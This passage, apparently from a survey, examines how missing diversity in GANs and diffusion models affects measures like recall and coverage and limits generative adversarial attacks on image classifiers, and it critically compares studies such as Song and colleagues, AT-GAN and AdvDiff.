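The feature extractor can also make a generator look far less diverse than it is. Naeem and colleagues scored spectrograms of spoken digits generated by a GAN. Features from a network trained on ImageNet gave a recall of 0.029 and a coverage of 0.020, which suggests almost total collapse. Features from a network with random parameters gave 0.572 and 0.653. These higher scores were more believable because the recordings included a variety of digits.

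Similarity scores are also limited by the features used to compare samples. When Friedman and Dieng compared photographs of cats, Inception features separated breeds, while raw pixels mainly separated light pictures from dark ones. Su and colleagues found that average pairwise distance detected extra topics poorly with two language models and reasonably well with a third.

Measuring variety with the target classifier's own features could hide the variety that matters for testing it. A classifier that has never learned to detect crossbars may give 7s with and without them nearly the same features, so the score would hardly change if the generator produced only one kind.

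### Which tests detect which form of collapse

A digit generator can fail on 7s in several ways, and each produces a different pattern of scores if the feature extractor detects the relevant differences.

| What the generator does | Recall | Coverage | Dropping score | Birthday test on the 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no 7s | Falls | Falls | Stays near 0 | Impossible |
| Makes varied 7s too rarely | Changes little | Falls slowly | Rises | Finds few duplicates |
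| Makes enough 7s, but nearly all alike | May stay high | Falls | Depends on the size of the balls | Finds duplicates early |

Recall and coverage are a good pair of measures to start with. If both are low, the generator probably doesn't reach part of the data. If recall is high but coverage is low, the generator reaches the data but makes some images too rarely or bunches its images together. The dropping score and the birthday test can help to separate these two explanations. The birthday test works best on one class at a time, as the difference between cars and aeroplanes on CIFAR-10 showed.

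A fidelity score such as precision is also needed. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) followed a diffusion model that generates microscope images. Late in training, its images kept becoming more realistic while their diversity fell. Choosing a version of the model by diversity alone would have favoured incoherent images, and choosing by realism alone would have favoured a version whose diversity had collapsed.

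The most relevant score depends on how someone uses the generator. Matched or clipped coverage is most relevant if they draw latent codes at random, and recall if they search them.

None of these scores is very sensitive to the loss of very rare images, because each is an average over the whole dataset. If one real image in a thousand is a 7 with a crossbar, losing all of them lowers recall or coverage by at most about 0.001. A tester who knows which images matter, such as real ones that the classifier gets wrong, can calculate coverage for those alone if there are enough of them to give a stable result. Stein and colleagues did not calculate recall or coverage for single ImageNet classes, because about 100 generated images per class were too few.

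## What GAN samples lack compared with real data

Recall and coverage estimate how much of the data a generator misses, but they don't identify the missing images. Most studies that identify them date from 2018 to 2022 and examined GANs that are now old.

Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018), in *A Classification–Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, used a classifier to measure how often GANs produce each class. They trained five GANs without labels on photographs from CelebA (celebrities) and LSUN (rooms and other scenes), using sets in which every class was equally common. A classifier trained on the same photographs then labelled the generated images. When the training set had three kinds of room, the generated classes were fairly balanced, but when it had five, some kinds almost disappeared. Different GANs often favoured the same classes, which suggests that some classes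 are easier to imitate than others. In some GANs, the most common class also changed sharply during training, much like the cycling between modes that unrolling reduces.

### Boundary distortion

Santurkar and colleagues also described boundary distortion, a loss of diversity at the edges of the distribution that counting classes can't detect. They demonstrated it with a single bell-shaped cloud of points in 75 dimensions, equally wide in every direction. The data had only one mode, so no modes were missing, but the GAN's samples spread much less in some directions than in others.

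To look for boundary distortion in photographs, the researchers trained one GAN on smiling faces and another on faces without a smile. They then trained two classifiers, a linear model and a deep network called a ResNet, to tell the two sets of generated faces apart, and tested them on real faces. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on real photographs, using either all 156,160 or a small random sample.

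| Training images | Linear model, training images (%) | Linear model, real test images (%) | ResNet, real test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,160 real | 85.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| About 2,440 real | 87.6 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| About 610 real | 91.5 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| About 150 real | 95.0 | 76.2 | 71.2 |
| WGAN | 96.8 | 83.4 | 65.3 |
| ALI | 94.5 | 80.1 | 55.8 |
| DCGAN | 100.0 | 77.1 | 63.3 |
| Improved GAN | 100.0 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
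| BEGAN | 98.5 | 69.5 | 64.1 |

A ResNet trained on about 150 real photographs did better than any ResNet trained on GAN images. Generating ten times as many GAN images raised the linear model's accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so the number of samples was not the main problem. The GAN faces were also recognisable, since a classifier trained on real photographs gave 93% to 98% of them the intended label.

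In the first column of results, which matters most for attacks, a linear model could separate nearly all the generated faces but only 85.7% of the real ones. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the GANs leave out many of the difficult faces near the boundary between the classes. But because a different GAN produced each class, the classifiers may have learned to tell the two GANs apart by small flaws in their images, which would not help with real photographs. The accuracies may therefore overstate how much variety is missing.

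### The classification accuracy score

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, largely avoided this problem by using one generator for all thousand ImageNet classes. They replaced every training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet on the generated images and measured its accuracy on real images. This accuracy is the classification accuracy score. It was 42.7% with images from BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN, and 73.1% with real training images. The correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses 65.9% and 91.5% of the time, respectively.

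Accuracy fell for nearly every class, but by different amounts. The classifier trained on GAN samples recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas in the test set. For six classes, including red foxes and strawberries, it did slightly better than the one trained on real images.

VQ-VAE-2, a generator that isn't a GAN, had a classification accuracy score of 54.8%, with no class at zero. Its FID was much worse than BigGAN-deep's (38.1 against 11.8), so a researcher choosing by FID would have picked the generator that was worse for this purpose. Like FID, the classification accuracy score mixes realism with variety, since unrealistic images could lower it as much as identical ones. But it gives a result for each class, so a tester can see which classes have problems.

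### Objects missing from scenes

A GAN can also leave things out of an image without making it look wrong. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to assign each pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to one of 336 kinds of object. They compared the average area each kind covered in the two sets. Two random sets of real bedroom images gave almost the same areas, so larger differences between real and generated images came from the generator.

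Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN, generated images of churches with too few people, cars and fences, and bedrooms with too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. StyleGAN came much closer to real bedrooms but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. Bau and colleagues summarised the differences with a version of FID calculated from object areas, which was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN.

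They then tested whether the generator could reproduce individual photographs containing objects missing from its samples. Finding the latent code that best reproduces a photograph is hard in a deep generator, so they searched for the best input to its later layers instead. Those layers can produce every image the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't produce an image, neither can the whole generator. On images the GAN had made itself, the search gave almost perfect copies. On real photographs, it reproduced a church but left out the large figure in front of it, and it also left out the parallel lines of a fence.

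The GAN left out objects such as people in front of churches and filled the space as though they had never been there, whereas Bau and colleagues had expected that it might draw them badly. Someone looking through the samples would see only convincing churches, and a tester who used them to check a classifier could easily miss its errors on churches with people in front.

### Repeated and missing faces

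Researchers have also measured how often face generators produce the same person. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* used a face-recognition network to search a million StyleGAN faces for those resembling a chosen face. The 80 closest matches to the most repeated face were almost identical to it, while the matches to a randomly chosen face were quite varied.

When a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ repeats a face, this is weaker evidence of low diversity than it seems, because the training set also repeats people. It has 30,000 photographs of 6,217 people, with up to 28 of the same person. A perfect generator would show a person with 28 photographs about 900 times in a million images. FFHQ is a better test because nobody appears twice in its 70,000 faces. On a repetition score from 0 to 1, the most repeated face scored 0.64 when StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ and 0.67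 when it was trained on CelebA-HQ. The study doesn't give scores for real photographs, so it's unclear how much of this repetition is abnormal.

The number of people a generator can make also depends on how different two faces must be to count as different people. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) estimated an upper limit for StyleGAN3 of 1.43 million identities if the face recognition system wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs of different people. The limit falls to about 18,000 if the system wrongly matches 1% of these pairs, and to 562 at 10%.

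In *Inclusive GAN*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) studied which kinds of face a generator misses. They trained StyleGAN2 on 30,000 CelebA photographs, each labelled for 40 attributes such as baldness or eyeglasses. For each real photograph, they searched the latent codes for the closest image the generator could make and measured the remaining difference, called the retrieval error. Rarer or more varied attributes tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The table shows four small groups they examined more closely.

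| Group | Share of photographs | Recall | Retrieval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 100% | 0.730 | 0.303 |
| Eyeglasses | 6% | 0.582 | 0.355 |
| Narrow eyes and heavy makeup | 4% | 0.543 | 0.272 |
| Bags under the eyes, high cheekbones and "attractive" | 4% | 0.736 | 0.263 |
| Bald | 2% | 0.461 | 0.301 |

Recall was much lower for three of the groups than for all faces, although the comparison isn't exact because Yu and colleagues used 1,000 images for each group and 30,000 for all faces. The group whose recall didn't drop was as rare as one of the other three, so rarity alone doesn't determine what a GAN misses.

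The retrieval errors are more encouraging for an attacker who searches the latent codes. Only faces with eyeglasses had a larger error than faces in general. Recall for bald faces was low, but a search could match them about as closely as other faces.

### Imbalanced data, training and truncation

A kind of image can be rare in a GAN's output because it was rare in the training data, because the GAN lost it during training, or because the user truncated the latent codes. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, separated the effects of data and truncation. They trained a StyleGAN2 variant on sets of 12,000 faces in which 20%, 50% or 80% were of Black people and the rest were of white people. Paid workers recorded the race they perceived in the generated faces. In every case, the proportions in the generated faces matched those in the training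 data within sampling error. The same was true for FFHQ, where about 4% of the faces were of Black people.

At a truncation level of 0.5, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% to 0%. When most of the training faces were of Black people, truncation removed white faces instead. StyleGAN's form of truncation moves every image towards the average face, so it removes whichever group is in the minority.

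These results don't contradict those of Yu and colleagues, because Maluleke and colleagues counted the faces in each group but didn't measure how varied those faces were.

Two experiments suggest that training itself also loses variety. The study of repeated faces trained StyleGAN on a set balanced by race and gender in which nobody appeared twice. The most repeated face still scored 0.62, so balancing the data did little to reduce repetition. Yu and colleagues kept the data the same but trained the generator to reduce the difference between each real photograph and its closest generated image, so that no photograph could go without a match. Recall for bald faces rose from 0.461 to 0.666, or to 0.842 when they matched only bald faces. The original training had therefore missed variety in the data. However, FID for all faces worsened from 9.4 to 11.6 with the general method and to 13.3 with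 the one for bald faces.

Truncation can't explain BigGAN-deep's low classification accuracy score. Ravuri and Vinyals got their best result, 42.7%, with almost no truncation, redrawing only latent values beyond ±3, which rarely occur. Redrawing values beyond ±0.4 cut the score to 5.1%, even though the Inception Score rose from 109 to 339.

A balanced training set can also lack variety. If one face in 50,000 has a certain feature, a random set of 30,000 faces has a 55% chance of containing none with it. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) proved that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score rises with the number of real samples. A generator that perfectly matches a finite training set may therefore be less diverse than the population the set was drawn from. They suggest this as one plausible cause of the diversity shortfall they found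 in modern generators, but the proof alone can't confirm it.

### Recent comparisons of GANs and diffusion models

Newer generators miss less of the variety in real data, but they still fall short of it. *CADMA* has the most detailed recent comparison, which applied matched coverage to images that other researchers had released. The test is from 2026, but the generators in the table date from 2019 to 2023. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of real images with no generated image nearby.

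| Dataset | Generator | Type | Matched coverage | Real images with none nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BigGAN | GAN | 0.461 | 36% |
| ImageNet | GigaGAN | GAN | 0.549 | 21% |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.571 | 21% |
| ImageNet | ADM | Diffusion | 0.492 | 20% |
| ImageNet | LDM | Diffusion | 0.757 | 15% |
| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 0.786 | 13% |
| Faces (FFHQ) | StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | 0.283 | 53% |
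| Faces (FFHQ) | StyleNAT | GAN | 0.561 | 25% |
| Faces (FFHQ) | LDM | Diffusion | 0.606 | 25% |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | Projected GAN | GAN | 0.109 | 71% |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | StyleGAN | GAN | 0.465 | 32% |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | DDPM | Diffusion | 0.439 | 30% |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | ADM with dropout | Diffusion | 0.687 | 23% |

The best diffusion model had the highest matched coverage on every dataset, but some GANs scored higher than other diffusion models. StyleGAN-XL scored higher than ADM, and StyleGAN scored slightly higher than DDPM. On faces, the best GAN and the diffusion model left about the same share of real images with no generated image nearby. Unrealistic images also lower matched coverage because they can't pair with real ones, so part of each gap reflects poor image quality. Even a perfect generator would leave some unusual real images without a match, because the method limits the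 size of their neighbourhoods.

*CADMA* also gives examples from CIFAR-10, where StyleGAN-XL made too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds, and nothing close to some of the dataset's old-fashioned aircraft and roosters.

Other recent measurements also mostly favor diffusion models. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists recall on ImageNet as 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.57 for DiT-XL/2. Its own single-pass generators reached 0.56 to 0.62, so a generator can match a diffusion model's recall without many steps. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), a fine-tuned version of the diffusion model Imagen raised the classification accuracy score to 69.2%, though with larger images than Ravuri and Vinyals used.

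Real data's advantage is larger for variety within a class. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) measured this with an entropy-based score related to the Vendi score. Real ImageNet images scored 54.2, DiT-XL-2 50.0, ADM 22.5 and BigGAN 17.0. The gap between real images and the best generator was wider for images made from text captions, where real photographs scored 40.5 and SDXL, the best generator tested, scored 30.3. Farnia and colleagues also found that real test images had higher Vendi scores than the output of every generator they tested.

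Users of diffusion models also trade variety for quality, as GAN users do with truncation. They usually do this with guidance, which pushes each image more strongly towards the requested class. In *CADMA*'s results, strong guidance raised DiT-XL-2's matched coverage from 0.786 to 0.826 because more of its images were realistic, but its collapse score also rose, from 0.042 to 0.145. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) changes the guidance to favour unusual images, which raises recall but worsens FID.

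### Why the missing images matter for attacks

A classifier is trained on fewer examples of rare inputs, so it's more likely to get them wrong. Maluleke and colleagues cite an audit by Buolamwini and colleagues in which all three facial-analysis systems tested did worse on people with darker skin. Someone who tested such a system on faces sampled with truncation from the FFHQ generator might see no Black faces and miss a serious failure.

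Even a partial loss of diversity can hide a classifier's weakness. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of common images and 20% of rare ones wrong, and rare images make up 5% of the data. Its overall error rate is 2.0%, and about half of its errors are on rare images. If a generator produces rare images at a tenth of their real frequency, the error rate on its samples is only 1.1%, and one error in eleven is on a rare image. The classifier then looks safer, and more consistent across common and rare images, than it is.

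Classifiers also make many of their errors near class boundaries. If a classifier puts the boundary between 1s and 7s in slightly the wrong place, it mislabels the digits that lie between its boundary and the one people would draw. A generator with boundary distortion makes few of these mislabeled digits, including the ones that are clear to people.

None of these studies tested a classifier on the real images that a GAN had missed, so the link between missing images and missed errors is an inference. Not all errors are rare or close to a natural boundary between classes. The adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues were close to ordinary images, so an attacker who can add small perturbations doesn't need a generator that produces unusual images.

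## Searching a trained generator for misclassified images

To attack a classifier, Song and colleagues trained a generator on ordinary images, then held it fixed while they searched for latent codes whose images the classifier gets wrong. This search can find errors only on images the generator can make, so it misses errors on any kinds of images the generator stopped making or never learned to make during training. Published results mostly measure how often an attack succeeds and how realistic its images look, so it is hard to tell how much this limit matters in practice.

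### The objective

Song and colleagues used an AC-GAN, whose generator G takes a class label y along with the latent code z. The attacker picks a class, say 7, and a wrong label, say 1. The search starts from a random code z⁰ and changes z so as to lower

$$-\log f\big(y_{\text{wrong}}\,|\,G(z,y)\big) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\log C\big(y\,|\,G(z,y)\big)$$

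Here f is the target classifier, C is the AC-GAN's own classifier, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. The first term falls as f becomes more confident that the image is a 1. The second term keeps the results varied, and is zero as long as each of the m numbers in the code stays within ε of its starting value. The third term falls as C becomes more confident that the image still shows a 7.

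At each step, a program works back through the classifier and the generator to calculate how each number in the code affects the total, then adjusts the code slightly. This requires full access to the target classifier. If a search fails, the program starts again from a new random code. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the classifier gives can replace the first term with one that rewards any wrong label.

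The third term depends on the hypothesis that C and the target classifier make largely unrelated mistakes. If both mistook a certain 7 for a 1, the term would steer the search away from a real error. In the MNIST experiments, though, Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero. The objective then did not check that the image still showed a 7, so the search relied on the generator to produce the requested digit.

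### The human check

Because of that reliance, people have to check the attack's results. The workers who labelled the images could choose a digit or answer that the image showed none. Their majority vote was correct for 99.6% of real MNIST digits, so carelessness explains little of the difference between their labels and the generator's.

Success rates varied widely between digits, which the averages don't show. Song and colleagues made 1,000 misclassified images of each digit against each of two defences with mathematical guarantees. For most digits, the workers saw the intended digit in 86% to 97% of the images. The figure was about 81% for 7s, and for 1s only 48% against one defence and 57% against the other. A person would therefore not recognise about half of the supposed errors on 1s as errors.

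The attack still got past defences that stop small perturbations. The stronger of the two defences guarantees that perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can succeed on at most 5.8% of the images, but the workers confirmed 88.8% of the generated images. Song and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't break the guarantee, because it doesn't cover newly generated images.

These rates leave out the failed searches, so they don't show how many starting codes had an error nearby.

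### What the search can reach

Song and colleagues observed that trying every code with every label in an ideal generator would, in principle, find every unrestricted adversarial example. With a real generator, the search can find only misclassified images that the generator can produce. If the generator never draws a 7 with a crossbar, the search will not reveal that a classifier misclassifies all such digits.

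Searching the latent space can make images that the generator rarely produces easier to find. Suppose that the codes for one failure region lie beyond a flat boundary in the latent space and make up one code in a thousand. If each code has 128 numbers and each number may move by 0.1, the search can move a code by a distance of up to 1.13, so it can reach the region from up to 2.5% of starting codes. For a region that holds one code in a million, the share is up to 0.015%. The search therefore makes the first region up to 25 times easier to find than random sampling does, and the second up to 150 times easier, but finding the second still takes thousands of attempts.

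The term that limits how far the code may move keeps the results varied, but it also keeps them close to images that the generator makes often. If a tester dropped this term, the searches could reach rarer regions, but more of them might end at the same easily found error.

Song and colleagues also mention a related attack that begins with a real image, finds a latent code for it and searches near that code. Low diversity affects this attack before the search starts, because a real image that the generator can't reproduce has no suitable code.

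Some evidence suggests that a fixed generator runs out of images that the classifier misclassifies. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) found that retraining a classifier on images from Song and colleagues' attack quickly stopped that attack, but the same approach did not stop their own, which adjusts the generator to each new version of the classifier. They reasoned that once the classifier is correct throughout the space being searched, the search has no more errors to find.

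An attacker can also produce images outside the generator's support by adding noise to its output. In a second version of Song and colleagues' attack, the search adjusts a small change to every pixel as well as the latent code. The success rate on MNIST was almost the same (85.0%, against 85.2% without noise), but transfer improved. Among images that people had confirmed, five other classifiers misclassified 5% to 23% of those made without noise and 15% to 37% of those made with it. Both versions used the same generator, so an attack's results can improve without the generator becoming more diverse.

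In the extreme case, the generator could be a fixed list of test images. Song and colleagues noted that their attack with noise is then effectively an ordinary perturbation attack. An attack of this kind succeeds on most undefended classifiers, even though the generator can't produce anything new.

### Distorted images and changed labels

Shifting the latent code further makes the classifier more likely to err, but it also makes the generator more likely to produce a poor image. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) give two reasons in *AdvDiff*. During training, the generator receives only codes drawn from a normal distribution, not codes shifted to mislead a classifier. Latent codes also have far fewer dimensions than images, so a small shift can change the whole image.

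A random code of 128 numbers illustrates the first reason. Its squared length is about 128, give or take 16. Moving every number away from zero by 0.1 raises this to about 150, which is still fairly ordinary. Moving every number by 1 raises it to about 460, far above that of any code the generator is likely to have received in training, and the generator has not been trained to produce a realistic image from such a code.

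The image may also stay realistic but change class. A real 1 is the image most likely to be classified as "1", and the first term of the objective rewards it as much as a genuine error. Between one digit and another, the generator produces ambiguous shapes, such as the blends of 0 and 6 from its steepest codes. Both classifiers and people are likely to disagree with the intended labels of these shapes.

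Dunn and colleagues measured this conflict while training a generator to make images that were both realistic and misclassified. They compared the direction of parameter change that would improve realism with the direction that would increase misclassification. When they trained the network from scratch, the two directions became almost exactly opposite. Starting from a generator that already made good images greatly reduced the conflict but did not remove it. The share of misclassified images still rose to nearly 100% while the images became noticeably unrealistic, so Dunn and colleagues applied the attack objective in only some training steps. BigGAN's Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12 when they adapted it to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label.

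Song and colleagues argued that when the classifier and the generator disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. They proved a bound on how far small changes to the input can move the average output of a random linear function, and the bound is lower when the function has fewer inputs and more outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so a small change to the code should affect the image less than a small change to the image affects the scores. But trained networks are neither linear nor random, and Song and colleagues described their assumptions as strong.

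The argument also leaves out the effect of selection. Suppose that 1% of a generator's images show the wrong digit, and that the classifier errs on 1% of the others. The generator is then at fault in about half of the images that the classifier labels differently from the intended digit. Dunn and colleagues saw something similar when they kept only such images from an ordinary GAN. People agreed with the intended digit for only 66% of them. After Dunn and colleagues trained the generator to attack the classifier, the figure was 80%, perhaps because classifier errors had become far more common.

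Dai and colleagues showed 20 people 50 digits made with Song and colleagues' GAN attack and 50 made with their own attack, which uses a diffusion model. The participants judged that the label had changed in 42.5% of cases for the GAN and 10.2% for the diffusion model. If the same shares held for all the successful images, the reported success rates against one simple classifier would fall from 88.5% to about 51% for the GAN and from 94.2% to about 85% for the diffusion model. These figures are rough because the study used only 50 images for each attack, and Song and colleagues' own workers had rejected far fewer images.

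### AT-GAN's claim of high diversity

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, claim that a GAN can produce highly diverse adversarial examples. Like Dunn and colleagues, they adapt the generator to the target classifier instead of searching its codes. They start with two copies of a trained generator, keep one copy, G₀, as it is, and train the other, G_a, to lower

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log f(y_{\text{wrong}}\,|\,G_a(z,y))\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\,\big\|G_0(z,y)+\rho-G_a(z,y)\big\|$$

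The first part rewards images that the target classifier mislabels. The second keeps each image close to the one the original generator makes from the same code, apart from a little random noise ρ. After training, any random code should produce an adversarial example without a search.

Wang and colleagues present three kinds of evidence. The first is AT-GAN's success on classifiers that other researchers' methods had hardened against perturbations. On four MNIST classifiers hardened with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard perturbation attack, AT-GAN succeeded on 90% to nearly 100% of images, compared with 6% to 81% for PGD itself and 45% to 88% for Song and colleagues' attack. Wang and colleagues describe the weakness of such classifiers as "indicating the high diversity of the generated examples". But a high success rate doesn't require varied images, because a classifier hardened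 against small perturbations may fail on a single kind of larger change.

The second kind of evidence comes from plots made with t-SNE, a method that draws images as points on a plane and puts similar ones close together. Wang and colleagues mixed 5,000 real test images with 5,000 adversarial ones and found that the classes stayed clearly separated with AT-GAN's images but blurred together with those from other attacks. This suggests that AT-GAN's 7s look like 7s, but a generator that made only a few kinds of 7 could leave the classes just as well separated.

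The third is a proof that AT-GAN's images are as diverse as real data under ideal conditions. It assumes that the original GAN has matched the data perfectly, which rules out mode collapse. The next step is that if each adversarial image is close enough to the original generator's image, the KL divergence between the two distributions approaches zero. This step is wrong, because a small distance between two images does not imply a small difference in their probabilities. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of the original generator's images of a class and all of the adversarial ones, the KL divergence of the adversarial distribution from the original one is at least log 100, or 4.6, no matter how little each image has changed.

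The second part of the objective gives a better reason to expect some diversity. If each adversarial image stays close to the original generator's image, the attack keeps most of that generator's variety, but it can't be expected to restore modes the generator had already lost. Wang and colleagues don't rely on recall, coverage or a search for near-duplicates among the adversarial images, any of which would test the claim directly.

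Dunn and colleagues made two other criticisms of an early version of AT-GAN. They argued that keeping images close to the originals stops the attack from exploring freely, and that the method assumes every image keeps its intended label, which they considered unlikely.

### GANs and diffusion models compared

Diffusion models usually cover more of the data than GANs do, so comparing attacks that use each kind of generator might show how much missing variety matters. Dai and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet. They ran Song and colleagues' attack with two GANs, BigGAN and the older SAGAN, and ran their own attack, AdvDiff, with a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image.

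AdvDiff influences the image while the model is still making it. After each denoising step, it nudges the partly finished image x towards the wrong label, which turns it into x′:

$$x' = x + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_x \log f\big(y_{\text{wrong}}\,|\,x\big)$$

The strength of the nudge depends on s, which the attacker sets, and on σₜ, the amount of noise at that step. The diffusion model keeps steering the image towards the intended class between nudges. AdvDiff also adjusts the starting noise according to how the target classifier labels the finished image, then repeats the process. Dai and colleagues expect many small nudges to distort the image less than one strong push on a GAN's latent code.

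They also tested two earlier diffusion attacks. AdvDiffuser adds PGD perturbations during the denoising steps, and DiffAttack alters existing images, which in this test came from the same diffusion model. The table gives precision and recall for each generator's ordinary images ("before") and for the attack images ("after"), and the attack's success rate against an undefended ResNet50, a common image classifier.

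| Attack and generator | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' attack, SAGAN | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 99.3 |
| Song and colleagues' attack, BigGAN | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 96.8 |
| AdvDiffuser, diffusion | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 95.4 |
| DiffAttack, diffusion | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 92.8 |
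| AdvDiff, diffusion | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99.8 |
| AdvDiff without a chosen wrong label, diffusion | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 99.5 |

Before any attack, BigGAN and the diffusion model had almost the same precision, but BigGAN's recall was less than a third of the diffusion model's. The attack using BigGAN still had a success rate only three percentage points below AdvDiff's and higher than those of the two other diffusion attacks. On this evidence, a generator can miss most of the data and still fool an undefended classifier nearly every time.

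Song and colleagues' analysis suggests why. Suppose that the classifier's score changes roughly in proportion to each number in the latent code, with weights w₁, …, w_m. Changing every number by ε in the most harmful direction then shifts the score by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{m}|w_i|$$

This sum grows with the length of the code, so many tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer. If most starting codes therefore have an error nearby, the attack can succeed from almost any of them, and the variety of the starting images has little effect on the success rate.

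### BigGAN's rise in recall

BigGAN's recall, a measure of diversity, rose from 0.21 to 0.35 under attack, while its precision fell. Dai and colleagues interpret the lower precision as a sign that the images got worse. They attribute the higher recall to many images no longer belonging to the requested class, rather than to greater diversity. Their examples include images that should show mushrooms but show something else.

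Their user study supports the idea that a GAN's labels often change, but it used an AC-GAN on handwritten digits, not BigGAN on photographs. The recall figures are weak evidence. Recall usually doesn't depend on labels, so an image that should show a mushroom but shows a dog raises it only if the image extends the generator's estimated support to real images it did not cover before. Precision rose along with recall for SAGAN, which doesn't fit the explanation. Recall even rose slightly for AdvDiff, which hardly ever changes the label, according to Dai and colleagues.

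Distorted images could also have raised recall, as they did in Naeem and colleagues' tests. Or the search may have found codes for unusual images that random sampling seldom produces, especially if the ordinary BigGAN images came from truncated codes. In that case, some of the added diversity would be real. One could distinguish between these explanations by having people label the BigGAN images, then calculating recall and coverage only for those that kept their class.

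### Transfer

Dai and colleagues tested images made against ResNet50 on other classifiers. BigGAN's images might transfer poorly if its low recall made its attack narrow. The table shows the success rates, in percent, on four of these classifiers.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | BEiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' attack, BigGAN | 30.8 | 35.3 | 30.1 | 69.4 |
| AdvDiff | 20.5 | 14.9 | 17.8 | 78.8 |
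| AdvDiff without a chosen wrong label | 52.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The BigGAN attack transferred better than the standard version of AdvDiff to three of the four classifiers. But standard AdvDiff aims for one particular wrong label, while the BigGAN attack, as Dai and colleagues describe it, only pushes the classifier away from the right one. The version of AdvDiff with that same objective transferred better than the BigGAN attack to all four. Both versions of AdvDiff used the same diffusion model, so the choice of objective can matter more for transfer than the choice of generator.

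Transfer rates may also overstate how well the GAN's images fool classifiers. If an image meant to show a mushroom shows something else, every competent classifier will assign a label other than "mushroom", and each mismatch counts as a success. Wang and colleagues likewise warned that less realistic images could transfer better.

The comparison provides little evidence about diversity because the GANs and the diffusion model differ in architecture and image quality as well as recall, and the attacks use different search methods. Before any attack, FID was 19.3 for BigGAN and 12.3 for the diffusion model. A fairer test would use one search method on two versions of the same generator that differ mainly in recall, and would count the failure regions found as well as the successes.

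Huang and Tang (2025) go further in *ScoreAdv*, blaming instability and mode collapse for the poor image quality of GAN attacks. Their main ImageNet table doesn't test this, since all the generative attacks in it use diffusion models. Like AdvDiff, ScoreAdv guides a diffusion model towards a wrong label, and it can copy parts of a reference photograph. It transferred slightly better than AdvDiff from ResNet50 to nine other classifiers, with an average success rate of 51.2% compared with 49.7%. The experiments used 1,000 images covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes, too few to measure variety within a class. Three of the four quality scores measure how close images are to a reference, and the fourth is FID.

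The two papers also report different results for the same attack, AdvDiffuser. Dai and colleagues, who wrote their own version of it, found that its images transferred from ResNet50 to Inception v3 in 20.0% of cases and to ViT-B in 18.5%. Huang and Tang report 43.3% and 37.5%. These differences between experimental setups are larger than most of the differences between attacks within either paper, so a GAN's result from one shouldn't be compared with a diffusion model's result from the other.

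### Whether the images pass as real

Researchers claim better image quality as the main advantage of diffusion attacks. Automatic scores support this, but people are harder to fool. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people of how modified various images looked. They tested six attacks, three that changed an image's colours and three that used diffusion models. To pass, an attack's images needed an average rating within 0.2 points of that for real photographs, and none of the six passed. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, also consistently flagged the images from four of the attacks.

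Fazlija and colleagues studied only attacks that modify an existing photograph, and their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example excludes images made from scratch. Their results therefore don't show whether a diffusion model's newly generated images look more real than a GAN's. Fazlija and colleagues found that good automatic scores can't replace human judgments, and they argue that earlier human studies, including those by Song and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, were not statistically sound enough to be conclusive.

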